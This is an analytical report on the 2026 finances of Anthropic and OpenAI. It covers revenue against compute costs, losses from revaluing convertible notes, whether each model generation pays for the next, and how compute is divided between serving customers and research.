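Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency". As Sacra points out, it doesn't measure gross margin precisely, because Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line covers research and training as well as inference. That broader measure is more useful for understanding who pays for scaling. Anthropic's coverage of 1.72 means that its sales exceeded the combined cost of serving customers and research compute.

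Two accounting choices affect the coverage ratio. The first is that Anthropic counts the full price of cloud sales as revenue, including the share the platforms keep. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If the platforms kept 20% of those sales, a share chosen only for illustration, counting just the money that reaches Anthropic would lower third-quarter revenue by about a tenth and the coverage ratio from 1.72 to 1.55.

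The other choice is whether to rent or own the machines. When Anthropic rents computers, the rent appears as an expense in the quarter it uses them. When it buys chips, it pays at once but spreads the expense over several years. Tully describes a move towards buying chips and installing them in data centres that other companies run. As the share of purchased chips grows, a quarter's compute expense will be a less reliable measure of the cash Anthropic paid for machines that quarter.

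Out of every $100 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $58 on compute and infrastructure and about $27 on staff and other running costs. That left $15, the company's "adjusted" operating profit, which excludes about $18 of pay in shares and non-cash donations. With those included, the company lost $3. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, gives an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Nearly $2 billion of the difference came from a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity.

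Pay in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders because it reduces the portion of the company they own. But it uses no cash, so the adjusted figure better shows whether customers' money covered the bills. Cash flow is consistent with the adjusted figure. Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using a net $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Some of the 2026 inflow may be interest on money from investors, since American accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash.

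In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, which left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. In the third quarter, operations brought in about $2.7 billion, but cash and short-term investments rose by about $0.2 billion, from $131.7 billion to $131.9 billion. Equipment purchases may account for much of the difference.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's cash from customers covered its research compute as well as all its other running costs. That had not happened in any earlier year.

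### Why the first-half loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 came mostly from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon alone put $8 billion into such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on Amazon's filings.

Suppose Northfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, borrows $1 billion and gives the lender the right to take 1% of the company instead of repayment. When investors value Northfield at $100 billion, that right is worth $1 billion. If they later value it at $500 billion, the right is worth $5 billion, and Northfield must record the $4 billion increase as a loss. Northfield pays no cash when it records this loss, which reflects the higher value of the stake its existing shareholders would give up to the lender.

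Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, and the notes rose with it. Parekh divides the resulting loss as follows:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Revaluation of agreements to sell further notes | −8.8 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 |
| Other items, such as interest (the remainder) | ≈ +1.2 |
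| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

The third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion was again mostly revaluation, which accounted for $21.9 billion. These losses therefore don't measure how much money Anthropic needed from investors. If anything, they reflect how eager investors had become, since a fall in the company's value would have produced a large paper profit.

### How much outside capital Anthropic has used

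A better measure compares what investors have put in with what remains. Parekh reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The rest is simple arithmetic, and no company has published the result as a figure of its own:

| To the end of June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Outside capital raised | 141.1 |
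| Cash and short-term investments still held | −131.7 |
| **Outside capital used** | **9.4** |
| Revenue since the start of 2023 | 21.3 |
| **Total spending implied** | **30.7** |

By this calculation, customers supplied about 69% of the money Anthropic had spent, and investors supplied 31%. The total is at least plausible, since compute for the same period cost about $18.5 billion according to the first table, which leaves $12 billion for salaries, cloud platforms' fees, equipment and everything else.

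The calculation has several weaknesses:

- It subtracts one very large number from another, so a small error in either changes the answer a great deal. Tully gives Anthropic's holdings as $122 billion. With that figure, the outside capital used would be $19 billion, about twice as much.
- Anthropic had bills that it had not yet paid at the end of June. Money that it owed to suppliers still counts here as money in the bank.
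- Some funding may never have arrived as cash. A supplier that invests can provide computing services, for example. Pay in shares also meets a cost without touching the bank balance, so the real resources that shareholders gave up were larger than $9.4 billion.
- Recognised revenue differs from cash received, and cloud platforms keep part of the revenue that Anthropic records.
- More than three-quarters of the revenue came in the last six months of the period. The average hides the years in which sales covered very little.

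Until 2026, Anthropic funded most of its spending with outside capital. It raised $110.8 billion in the first half of that year, so it had raised about $30 billion before then. Its cash flows for the half-year imply that it held roughly $17 billion at the end of 2025. It had therefore used about $13 billion of outside capital by then, against $5 billion of revenue, which means investors had supplied more than 70% of its spending. In the next six months, Anthropic used no outside capital on balance and added about $3.4 billion to its reserves.

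Even the $13 billion may be too high. Fortune reported that Anthropic was on pace to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025, which would leave about $10 billion of the total for earlier years. Anthropic spent perhaps $2 billion on compute in 2023 and 2024 combined. Staff and other expenses could explain some of the gap, but part of the money counted as "raised" may not have come as cash or may have gone to something other than running the company.

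The order of events is more certain than the exact sums. Investors paid for most of the research that produced the models of 2023 to 2025, and sales of those models then covered the next round of work. Without that investment, Anthropic would have had little to sell, so customers' high cumulative share of its funding does not mean that it could have reached this point on sales alone.

Anthropic also kept raising money after its operations began producing cash. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering ever, and that its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed a price between $70 and $78. Under those terms, existing shareholders would sell about 3%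 of the shares on offer, so nearly all of the money would go to the company.

The offering raised about twelve times as much as Anthropic's operations had produced in nine months. The company already held more than $130 billion and was raising money for future compute, including commitments of about $895 billion. Until now, investors' money has mostly gone into reserves, so the amount used is a poor guide to how much the next stage of scaling will need.

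### OpenAI's sales and losses

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $19.18 billion on research and development, about one and a half times its revenue. Even if serving customers had cost nothing, its revenue would not have covered that spending.

Research and development spending covers more than compute, since it includes researchers' pay. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. That implies about $16.7 billion in 2025, for a compute coverage of about 0.78. This total includes inference but is still smaller than the research and development budget, so if both figures are right, at least $2.5 billion of that budget went on something other than compute.

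OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. It then rose by almost half, to $10 billion, in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). New models, large price cuts and a push into agents helped. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) reports that, according to Brockman, the company's enterprise business doubled during the quarter and now provides more than half of revenue.

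OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Adding the loss to revenue shows that costs grew too, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Costs grew by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, so the loss widened, although it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter and, as 金融界 cautions, does not equal the cash that OpenAI used.

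OpenAI earned about $22.4 billion in the first nine months. It told investors that its revenue run rate at the end of September was roughly $50 billion a year, or a little over $4 billion a month. If it earns $12.5–15 billion in the last quarter, revenue for the year will be $35–37 billion. That would cover 70–75% of the $50 billion in planned compute spending that Brockman gave, slightly less than in 2025. The estimate is rough because OpenAI may have spent more or less than planned. But it suggests that OpenAI has raised compute spending about as fast as revenue, while Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending.

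Accounts differ on what a larger projection, $665 billion, measures. Some describe it as the cash that OpenAI expects to burn, and others as its expected spending on compute. These are very different, because cash burn is what remains to be financed after customers have paid. If OpenAI spent $50 billion on compute in 2026 and increased the amount by half every year, which is slower than its recent growth, it would spend $659 billion from 2026 to 2030. To burn $665 billion over the same five years, it would have to spend about $900 billion in all, even if sales never rose above September's rate. Compute spending is therefore the more plausible reading, but this is an inference from the size of the number and would need to be confirmed against the original projection. The $665 billion figure is not a sound estimate of how much OpenAI needs from investors.

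### Filed figures and leaked ones

Anthropic's numbers deserve more trust than OpenAI's because a prospectus must contain audited full-year accounts, and the company is legally liable for false statements in it. Its part-year figures deserve less trust than its full-year ones because such figures are usually unaudited. The most recent evidence that sales exceed compute costs comes from Anthropic's third-quarter results, which are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

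A person familiar with the matter disclosed OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A Wall Street Journal reporter later saw documents about the losses. These reports agree, but all of them are based on what the company told its investors on a single day.

Journalists published many of Anthropic's figures before the company filed them, so its case gives some idea of how reliable such leaks are. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the early numbers for the first two quarters, and Wheatley's (2026) *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* gives the one for the third.

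| Anthropic, $ billion | Before filing | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter 2026 | 4.8 | 4.73 |
| Revenue, second quarter 2026 | 10.9 (expected) | 11.56 |
| Operating profit, second quarter 2026 | 0.56 (expected) | 0.97 |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | 16.8 | 16.96 |
| Revenue, all of 2026 | up to 18 (forecast) | 33.2 in nine months |

The early revenue figures for quarters that had already ended were within about 2% of the filed ones. Profit was much harder to predict than revenue because it is a small difference between two large sums. The forecast for the year was wrong by more than $15 billion three months before the year ended. If OpenAI's leaks are similarly reliable, $10 billion is a good estimate of its third-quarter revenue, but its projections for later years deserve little weight.

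OpenAI has also fallen short of its own figures. The run rate of about $50 billion that it gave in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The lower figure fits the quarterly total of $10 billion. The run rate in August was just over $40 billion, according to You and Bye. Monthly sales of $2.5 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September would match both run rates and add up to the quarterly total. A run rate of $70 billion in September would have required sales of $5.8 billion that month, leaving about $2.1 billion each for July and August, less than the monthly average of the previous quarter.

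### The two companies compared

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the two companies were growing at nearly the same rate, but their financial positions were very different.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10 |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
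| Adjusted operating costs | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.5 | −10.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of adjusted costs | 1.17 | 0.48 |
| Pay in shares, left out above | ≈ 1.1 | 2.6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI record cloud sales differently, which affects their reported revenue but cannot explain the gap between their results. Each company also chooses what to exclude from its adjusted result. Anthropic, for example, excludes its non-cash donations. When share-based pay and those donations are included, Anthropic lost $0.6 billion in the quarter and OpenAI lost $13.5 billion.

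Revenue from customers covered a little under half of OpenAI's adjusted costs, and investors had to provide most of the rest. That revenue helped pay for scaling and probably gave investors a reason to stay, but the accounts don't show which investors responded to sales and which would have invested anyway.

If outside money ran out, OpenAI would have to close a gap of nearly $11 billion a quarter by raising prices, selling more or cutting its spending by about half. Anthropic could carry on at its present size, but it could not keep growing at its present speed unless sales also kept rising. Its adjusted profit in the third quarter would have covered an increase of about 25% in its compute bill, which had just grown by 78% in three months.

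## Whether one generation of models pays for the next

A developer's yearly accounts combine revenue from existing models with the cost of building future ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this makes a healthy business look like a failing one. In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he suggested treating each model as a separate company with its own training cost and revenue.

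In his example, which he called "cartoonish", each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and brings in twice its cost the following year. He left out the cost of serving customers.

| $ billion | Sales of the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result for the year | Eventual profit on the model trained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
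| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | +1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | +10, if the pattern continues |

Every model makes a profit, but the company loses more each year because sales of each model cover only a fifth of the cost of the next one. Over the three years, it spends $11.1 billion and takes in $2.2 billion, so investors have to supply the other $8.9 billion.

Suppose a model's sales, minus the cost of serving customers, equal *R* times its development cost, and the next model costs *g* times as much to develop. The model is profitable if *R* is above 1, but it pays for its successor only if *R* is at least *g*. Amodei claims that *R* is above 1, which can be true even if investors pay for most of the scaling.

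He gave a fuller version in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. Here *R* is 3 and *g* is 10, so the $3 billion left after running costs covers 30% of the spending on the next model.

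Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a narrower claim in August 2025. He said OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). A company can make money on every answer it sells and still replace the model before those profits cover the cost of training it. Altman later came closer to Amodei's position, saying that OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if it were not increasing its training spending so aggressively, according to Search Engine Journal.

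Neither Collison nor Amodei gave figures for a real model. Collison suggested that models paid back their cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to make any specific claim but said the business looked "very viable" model by model.

### What GPT-5 earned and cost

Epoch AI tested the claim on OpenAI, the developer for which it had the most financial data. It published the results in January 2026 and revised them in March. Since it had no sales figures for individual models, it counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was the company's main model, from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11.

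| GPT-5's tenure, rounded estimates | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference compute, including free users | −4 |
| **Gross profit** | **2** |
| Staff who ran and sold the products | −1 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Result before R&D** | **about 0** |
| R&D in the four months before release | 5 |

On these figures, GPT-5's sales repaid about 40% of the research that preceded it.

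Epoch AI estimated revenue during GPT-5's tenure from two reported figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. Steady growth between those points gives an average of nearly $1.5 billion a month. To estimate inference spending, Epoch AI started from a reported gross margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models that year. GPT-5's tenure brought in 47% of the year's revenue, so Epoch AI assigned it 47% of that spending and added a little for other equipment. If OpenAI's margin improved late in the year, GPT-5 did better than this estimate suggests.

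The R&D figure comes from an estimate of $15 billion for all of 2025, made up of $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for staff and about $2 billion for data, offices and other equipment. Epoch AI counted only what OpenAI spent between April 16, when it released its earlier model o3, and August 7, which Epoch AI estimated at 35% of the year's total, or $5.3 billion. This share looks too high. If spending grew steadily at Epoch AI's assumed rate of 2.3 times a year, only about 29% of it, or $4.3 billion, would fall between those dates. But the $15 billion is probably too low, since OpenAI was later reported to have spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025. Taking 29% of that gives about $5.5 billion, so the two corrections nearly cancel and $5 billion remains a reasonable figure.

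Epoch AI tested how much its guesses mattered by repeatedly drawing each uncertain cost at random from a range of plausible values and recalculating the margins. Its central estimate of the gross margin was 30%, and 90% of the results fell between 25% and 45%. The operating margin before R&D was −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%. Even a 45% gross margin would have produced only $2.7 billion of gross profit, about half the R&D bill. These ranges reflect uncertainty about the cost of running the products, but not about R&D.

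The estimates support only part of what Altman said. OpenAI made a gross profit on inference, but without any R&D it would roughly have broken even, which is far from "very profitable". It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an agreement. Epoch AI left this payment out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and is not a cost of running models. With the payment included, OpenAI made a loss even before R&D.

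### Which research belongs to which model

Epoch AI says there is no clean way to assign research to a single model. Work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably helped GPT-5, and some experiments failed and contributed nothing to it. OpenAI was also already developing GPT-5.1 while it was selling GPT-5.

The answer also depends on which costs are counted. Amodei's examples use the cost of training a model. If that covers only the final training run, the cost is much smaller than total R&D, and a popular model can easily look profitable. But a company can't do the final run without first paying researchers and running experiments, many of which fail, so total R&D is the better measure of whether sales can sustain scaling. Epoch AI's rule assigns each model the cost of research done since the last major release, which also has the practical advantage of counting every dollar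 exactly once.

One sound reply to the study is that research for GPT-5 will also help later models, so GPT-5 should not bear the full $5 billion cost. To break even, it would have had to pass $3 billion of that on to later models. But by the same reasoning, GPT-5 should also bear part of the cost of the models before it. Suppose every model passes half of its research cost to the next. At Epoch AI's growth rate, OpenAI would have spent about $3.8 billion in the four months before o3's release. GPT-5 would then bear $1.9 billion from that period and $2.5 billion of its own costs, for a total of $4.4 billion, which is only about an eighth less than the original $5 billion.

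### How long a model needs to pay for itself

The time a model needs to earn back its cost is

payback time = development cost / monthly gross profit.

GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion over four months comes to $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, it would have needed ten months to repay $5 billion, but its tenure was only four. The margin makes a large difference to this result:

| Gross margin on $1.5 billion of monthly revenue | Monthly gross profit ($ billion) | Months to repay $5 billion | Gross profit in four months ($ billion) |
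|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.50 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 83% | 1.25 | 4.0 | 5 |

The 50% row matches the first version of Epoch AI's study, which put gross profit at $3 billion. Epoch later raised its estimate of inference costs, which lengthened the payback time by more than three months but did not change the conclusion. Leaving out free users would not change it either. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on serving paying users, which implies a margin of about 66% on those users and a payback time of just over five months.

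More time on the market would have helped GPT-5 recover its R&D costs, and it arguably had more than four months because GPT-5.2 belonged to the same family. By Epoch AI's estimate, the family had earned about $4 billion in gross profit by early March 2026, but developing GPT-5.2 had probably raised total R&D costs to more than $7 billion. Three more months of sales might have closed the gap.

The formula overstates the benefit of keeping a model in place longer, because the developer keeps paying for research while the model is on sale. OpenAI was spending about $1.25 billion a month on R&D before GPT-5's release. If it had kept GPT-5 as its main model for ten months and continued spending at that rate, GPT-5 would have earned back its own $5 billion cost, but OpenAI would have spent $12.5 billion on its successor. Sales can cover continued scaling only if monthly gross profit catches up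 with monthly R&D spending.

The effect on revenue also depends on why a model's tenure ends. When a developer replaces its own model, most customers move to the new one and keep paying, but the developer loses the revenue from customers who leave for a rival. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's short tenure to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

Patel used this point to challenge Amodei's picture of each model as a company. He said a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. If so, the next model is more like maintenance than a new investment, since the company must pay for it to keep its existing sales.

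Amodei replied that training costs cannot multiply forever, because they would eventually exceed what the economy can pay. Once each model costs about as much as the last, *g* is close to 1, and a company whose models are profitable is also profitable. He expects margins to survive because few companies can afford to enter the business and because the models differ. He compared the business to cloud computing, where three or four large companies compete and still make money.

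Events in 2026 suggest that Patel's two months is too short. According to Mowshowitz, users disliked several of Anthropic's models in the third quarter, while OpenAI's newest model was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half in those three months. But this is only a mild test, since Anthropic never stopped developing new models.

### Losses now for profits later

Epoch AI does not regard GPT-5's loss as a sign of failure. Young technology companies often lose money for years while they grow. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023. OpenAI's revenue was tripling annually at the time of the study. A model that never earns back its cost can still attract customers and help its developer raise money for a better one. Developers can also earn more from existing users. Epoch AI estimated that advertising in ChatGPT could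 add $2–15 billion a year without any growth in users.

This defence may well justify the losses, but on this view investors still pay for the next generation. It also depends on R&D spending eventually growing more slowly than revenue, and Epoch AI says investors might doubt that it will.

The risk is greatest at the end of the sequence because the last model is the most expensive. In Amodei's table, the first two models earn a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If progress then stopped and the $10 billion model sold no better than the one before it, the company would lose $8 billion on that model. Amodei acknowledged that developers might overshoot in this way but described the result as a one-time loss, after which the business would return to its earlier size. Altman also said that concern about OpenAI's spending would be reasonable if the company had large amounts of compute it could not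 sell at a profit.

### What the 2026 accounts change

When Epoch AI published its study, it thought other developers were plausibly in a similar position to OpenAI, partly because Anthropic had projected a gross margin of about 40%. Anthropic's 2026 accounts no longer fit that description. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

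Company-wide figures allow a version of the same test. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded all of its costs, including R&D but excluding its matching of employees' charitable gifts. Gross profit was therefore larger than that quarter's R&D spending, and it probably exceeded the previous quarter's by even more, because Anthropic spent much less on compute then. On this evidence, Anthropic's models repaid the research behind them and also paid for work on their successors, which is more than Amodei had claimed.

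Anthropic did this without relying on any one model for long. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of its current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its monthly gross profit. Even if every chip Anthropic paid for in the third quarter had served customers, its gross profit would have been $7.1 billion, or $2.4 billion a month. That would repay the $5 billion R&D bill for GPT-5 in about two months, although Anthropic's own R&D bill may be larger. Its margin on serving customers may also be much higher than OpenAI's was in 2025. The title of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a margin of 85%, but that is comparable with Epoch AI's 30% for OpenAI only if both figures subtract the same costs, including the cost of free users.

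Part of Anthropic's profit may have come from underestimating demand. Amodei told Patel that a developer orders compute in advance and makes a profit when demand exceeds its forecast, because customers then use machines it had meant for research. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of compute and uses half of it to earn $150 billion in revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers wanted only half as much, the company would lose $25 billion but have $75 billion of compute for research. Anthropic's sales in 2026 far exceeded its forecast, so they may have paid for less research than the company wanted to do.

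OpenAI is probably still not recovering its R&D spending. If its gross margin had risen to 50%, its $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have left a gross profit of $5 billion. At the same margin, it would have spent about $13.4 billion in the previous quarter on everything other than serving customers. R&D was about three-quarters of such costs in Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, and the same share here would be about $10 billion, twice the gross profit. OpenAI's losses have not shrunk steadily relative to revenue either. The aggregator TensorFeed gives a loss of $1.22 per dollar of revenue for the first quarter, which is smaller than the second quarter's, though it may use a different measure.

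## How compute is divided between customers and research

Revenue can contribute to frontier scaling only if it pays for compute that researchers can use. A company might earn a great deal from a popular product but spend nearly all of it answering users. Only part of the compute used for research goes into the training runs that produce released models.

### Estimates of the split

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and about $2 billion on inference in 2024. It based the estimate on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, which relied on forecasts for the last quarter. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and doubled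 that figure to $2 billion. If it had guessed four years, its estimate for R&D compute would have been $7 billion. OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion makes the inference figure somewhat more credible, because together they imply a believable gross margin of about 50%.

The table compares that year with later estimates. The OpenAI figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI's January 2026 study of GPT-5's sales and costs, described in the previous section. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, from their share listings. The last row uses figures from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The last column shows revenue minus spending on inference compute, divided by spending on R&D compute. At 100%, revenue from customers would cover all the inference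 and R&D compute but leave nothing for salaries.

| Developer and period | R&D compute ($ billion) | Inference compute ($ billion) | R&D share of the two | Revenue left after inference, relative to R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% | 38% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 49% | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% | 44% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 79% | 11% |
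| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 95% | 10% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of 8.9 | under 3.0 | over half | over 180% |

Research's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about three-quarters to a half in one year. R&D compute grew by two-thirds, but the bill for inference, the compute used to serve customers, grew almost fivefold.

Anthropic's inference spending, by contrast, fell relative to its revenue between 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the 2026 period, the most recent for which any developer's split is available, serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending and at most about 18% of its revenue. The 2025 figures come from leaked projections and may treat free users differently, but a change of definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was three and a half times its revenue for all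 of 2025, while its inference bill was at most 10% larger.

The split is harder to estimate for Google and Meta, because both also use chips for advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's compute was equivalent to 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and says the range is wide because of uncertainty about how Google divides its compute internally.

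In future, developers may publish more about how they divide compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow three figures, including compute allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and research done by AI itself used about 12%. These are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much compute served customers.

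### What research compute buys

The final training run produces the version of a model that a developer releases. OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million in 2024, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies the same calculation to two Chinese companies and finds 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), and models that were never released.

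MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released one quarter later, since the work comes first. They then estimated what each final run cost:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu vary the price from $1.50 to $3 and, for most kinds of training, utilisation from 15% to 35%.

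Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, than about the number of computing operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, most of the total for all of OpenAI's final training runs. With every assumption at its upper limit, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the year's spending on R&D compute. The finding that final runs account for a minority of that spending is therefore much more reliable than the specific estimate of 9.6%.

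The Chinese figures are also uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and the upper figure exceeds the central estimate for all of MiniMax's runs combined. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs in MiniMax's total drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai reported only the computing services it bought from others, so any research on its own machines would make its true share of final runs smaller.

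All three figures are also percentages of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people decide what to try next. If final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs that accounted for a tenth of the spending would perform 18% of the operations.

### When customers and researchers want the same machines

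Northfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, spends $5 billion on inference and $8 billion on R&D compute. If customers' use rises by 60% before any new machines arrive, inference takes $8 billion worth of capacity, leaving $5 billion worth for research. Northfield then has far more revenue but over a third less compute for research until it can use the money to add machines, which can take a year or longer.

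AI companies seemed to run short of compute in 2026. In late March, heavy users of Claude reported reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate plans. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, rose to four million a week. Lennart Heim, an AI compute researcher, told the magazine that flat fees don't work well because someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. He thought AI companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everybody keep some access.

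Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing three- to fourfold. A November figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was slightly higher, with capacity to run agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand. That capacity grew faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold, because newer systems get more work out of each unit of compute.

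There is less evidence that chip prices are rising, and most of it comes from Anthropic's accounts. Sacra reports that the company blamed most of the third-quarter fall in its margin on $5 billion of expensive short-term contracts. A premium for short notice doesn't show that rental prices have risen generally, though Heim also described a memory shortage and fully booked factories. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the quarter's loss to these contracts. That overstates their role, because the company's charitable matching alone cost more than the loss.

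It is less clear that research suffered than the queues suggest. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, which is the most direct sign that research gave way to customers. But the stated purpose was to reduce costs, and this scheduling only delays training jobs. Anthropic also kept most of its compute for R&D in the months when it was rationing paying subscribers. If customers had come first, their share of the compute should have risen sharply. It seems instead that Anthropic made customers bear much of the shortage, and later paid a high price to relieve it.

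Anthropic could relieve its compute shortage by spending more, partly because other companies had capacity to rent out. Epoch AI pointed out in May that frontier developers did not yet use most of the world's AI compute. The industry as a whole has no such reserve. When every developer's sales rise faster than factories can make chips, some of the extra revenue goes to chip makers and data-centre owners as higher prices instead of funding more research.

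### Moving capacity back to research

Compute bought for customers can also help research, and does so every day on a small scale. Heim notes that inference peaks while people are awake, whereas training runs continuously. If a developer buys 100 machines to serve customers at the busiest hour but needs only 60 for them on average, an average of 40 are free for research over the day.

Spare serving capacity suits synthetic data generation and many small experiments better than large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. It also suits much of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because this consists largely of running the model, as ordinary customer use does. Developers have come to rely more on these kinds of work.

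Larger amounts of compute would move from customers to research if sales fell short of expectations. Axios quotes Amodei saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. In his example from the previous section, weak sales left the company with a loss and more machines for research, which it could use only while investors kept paying the rent.

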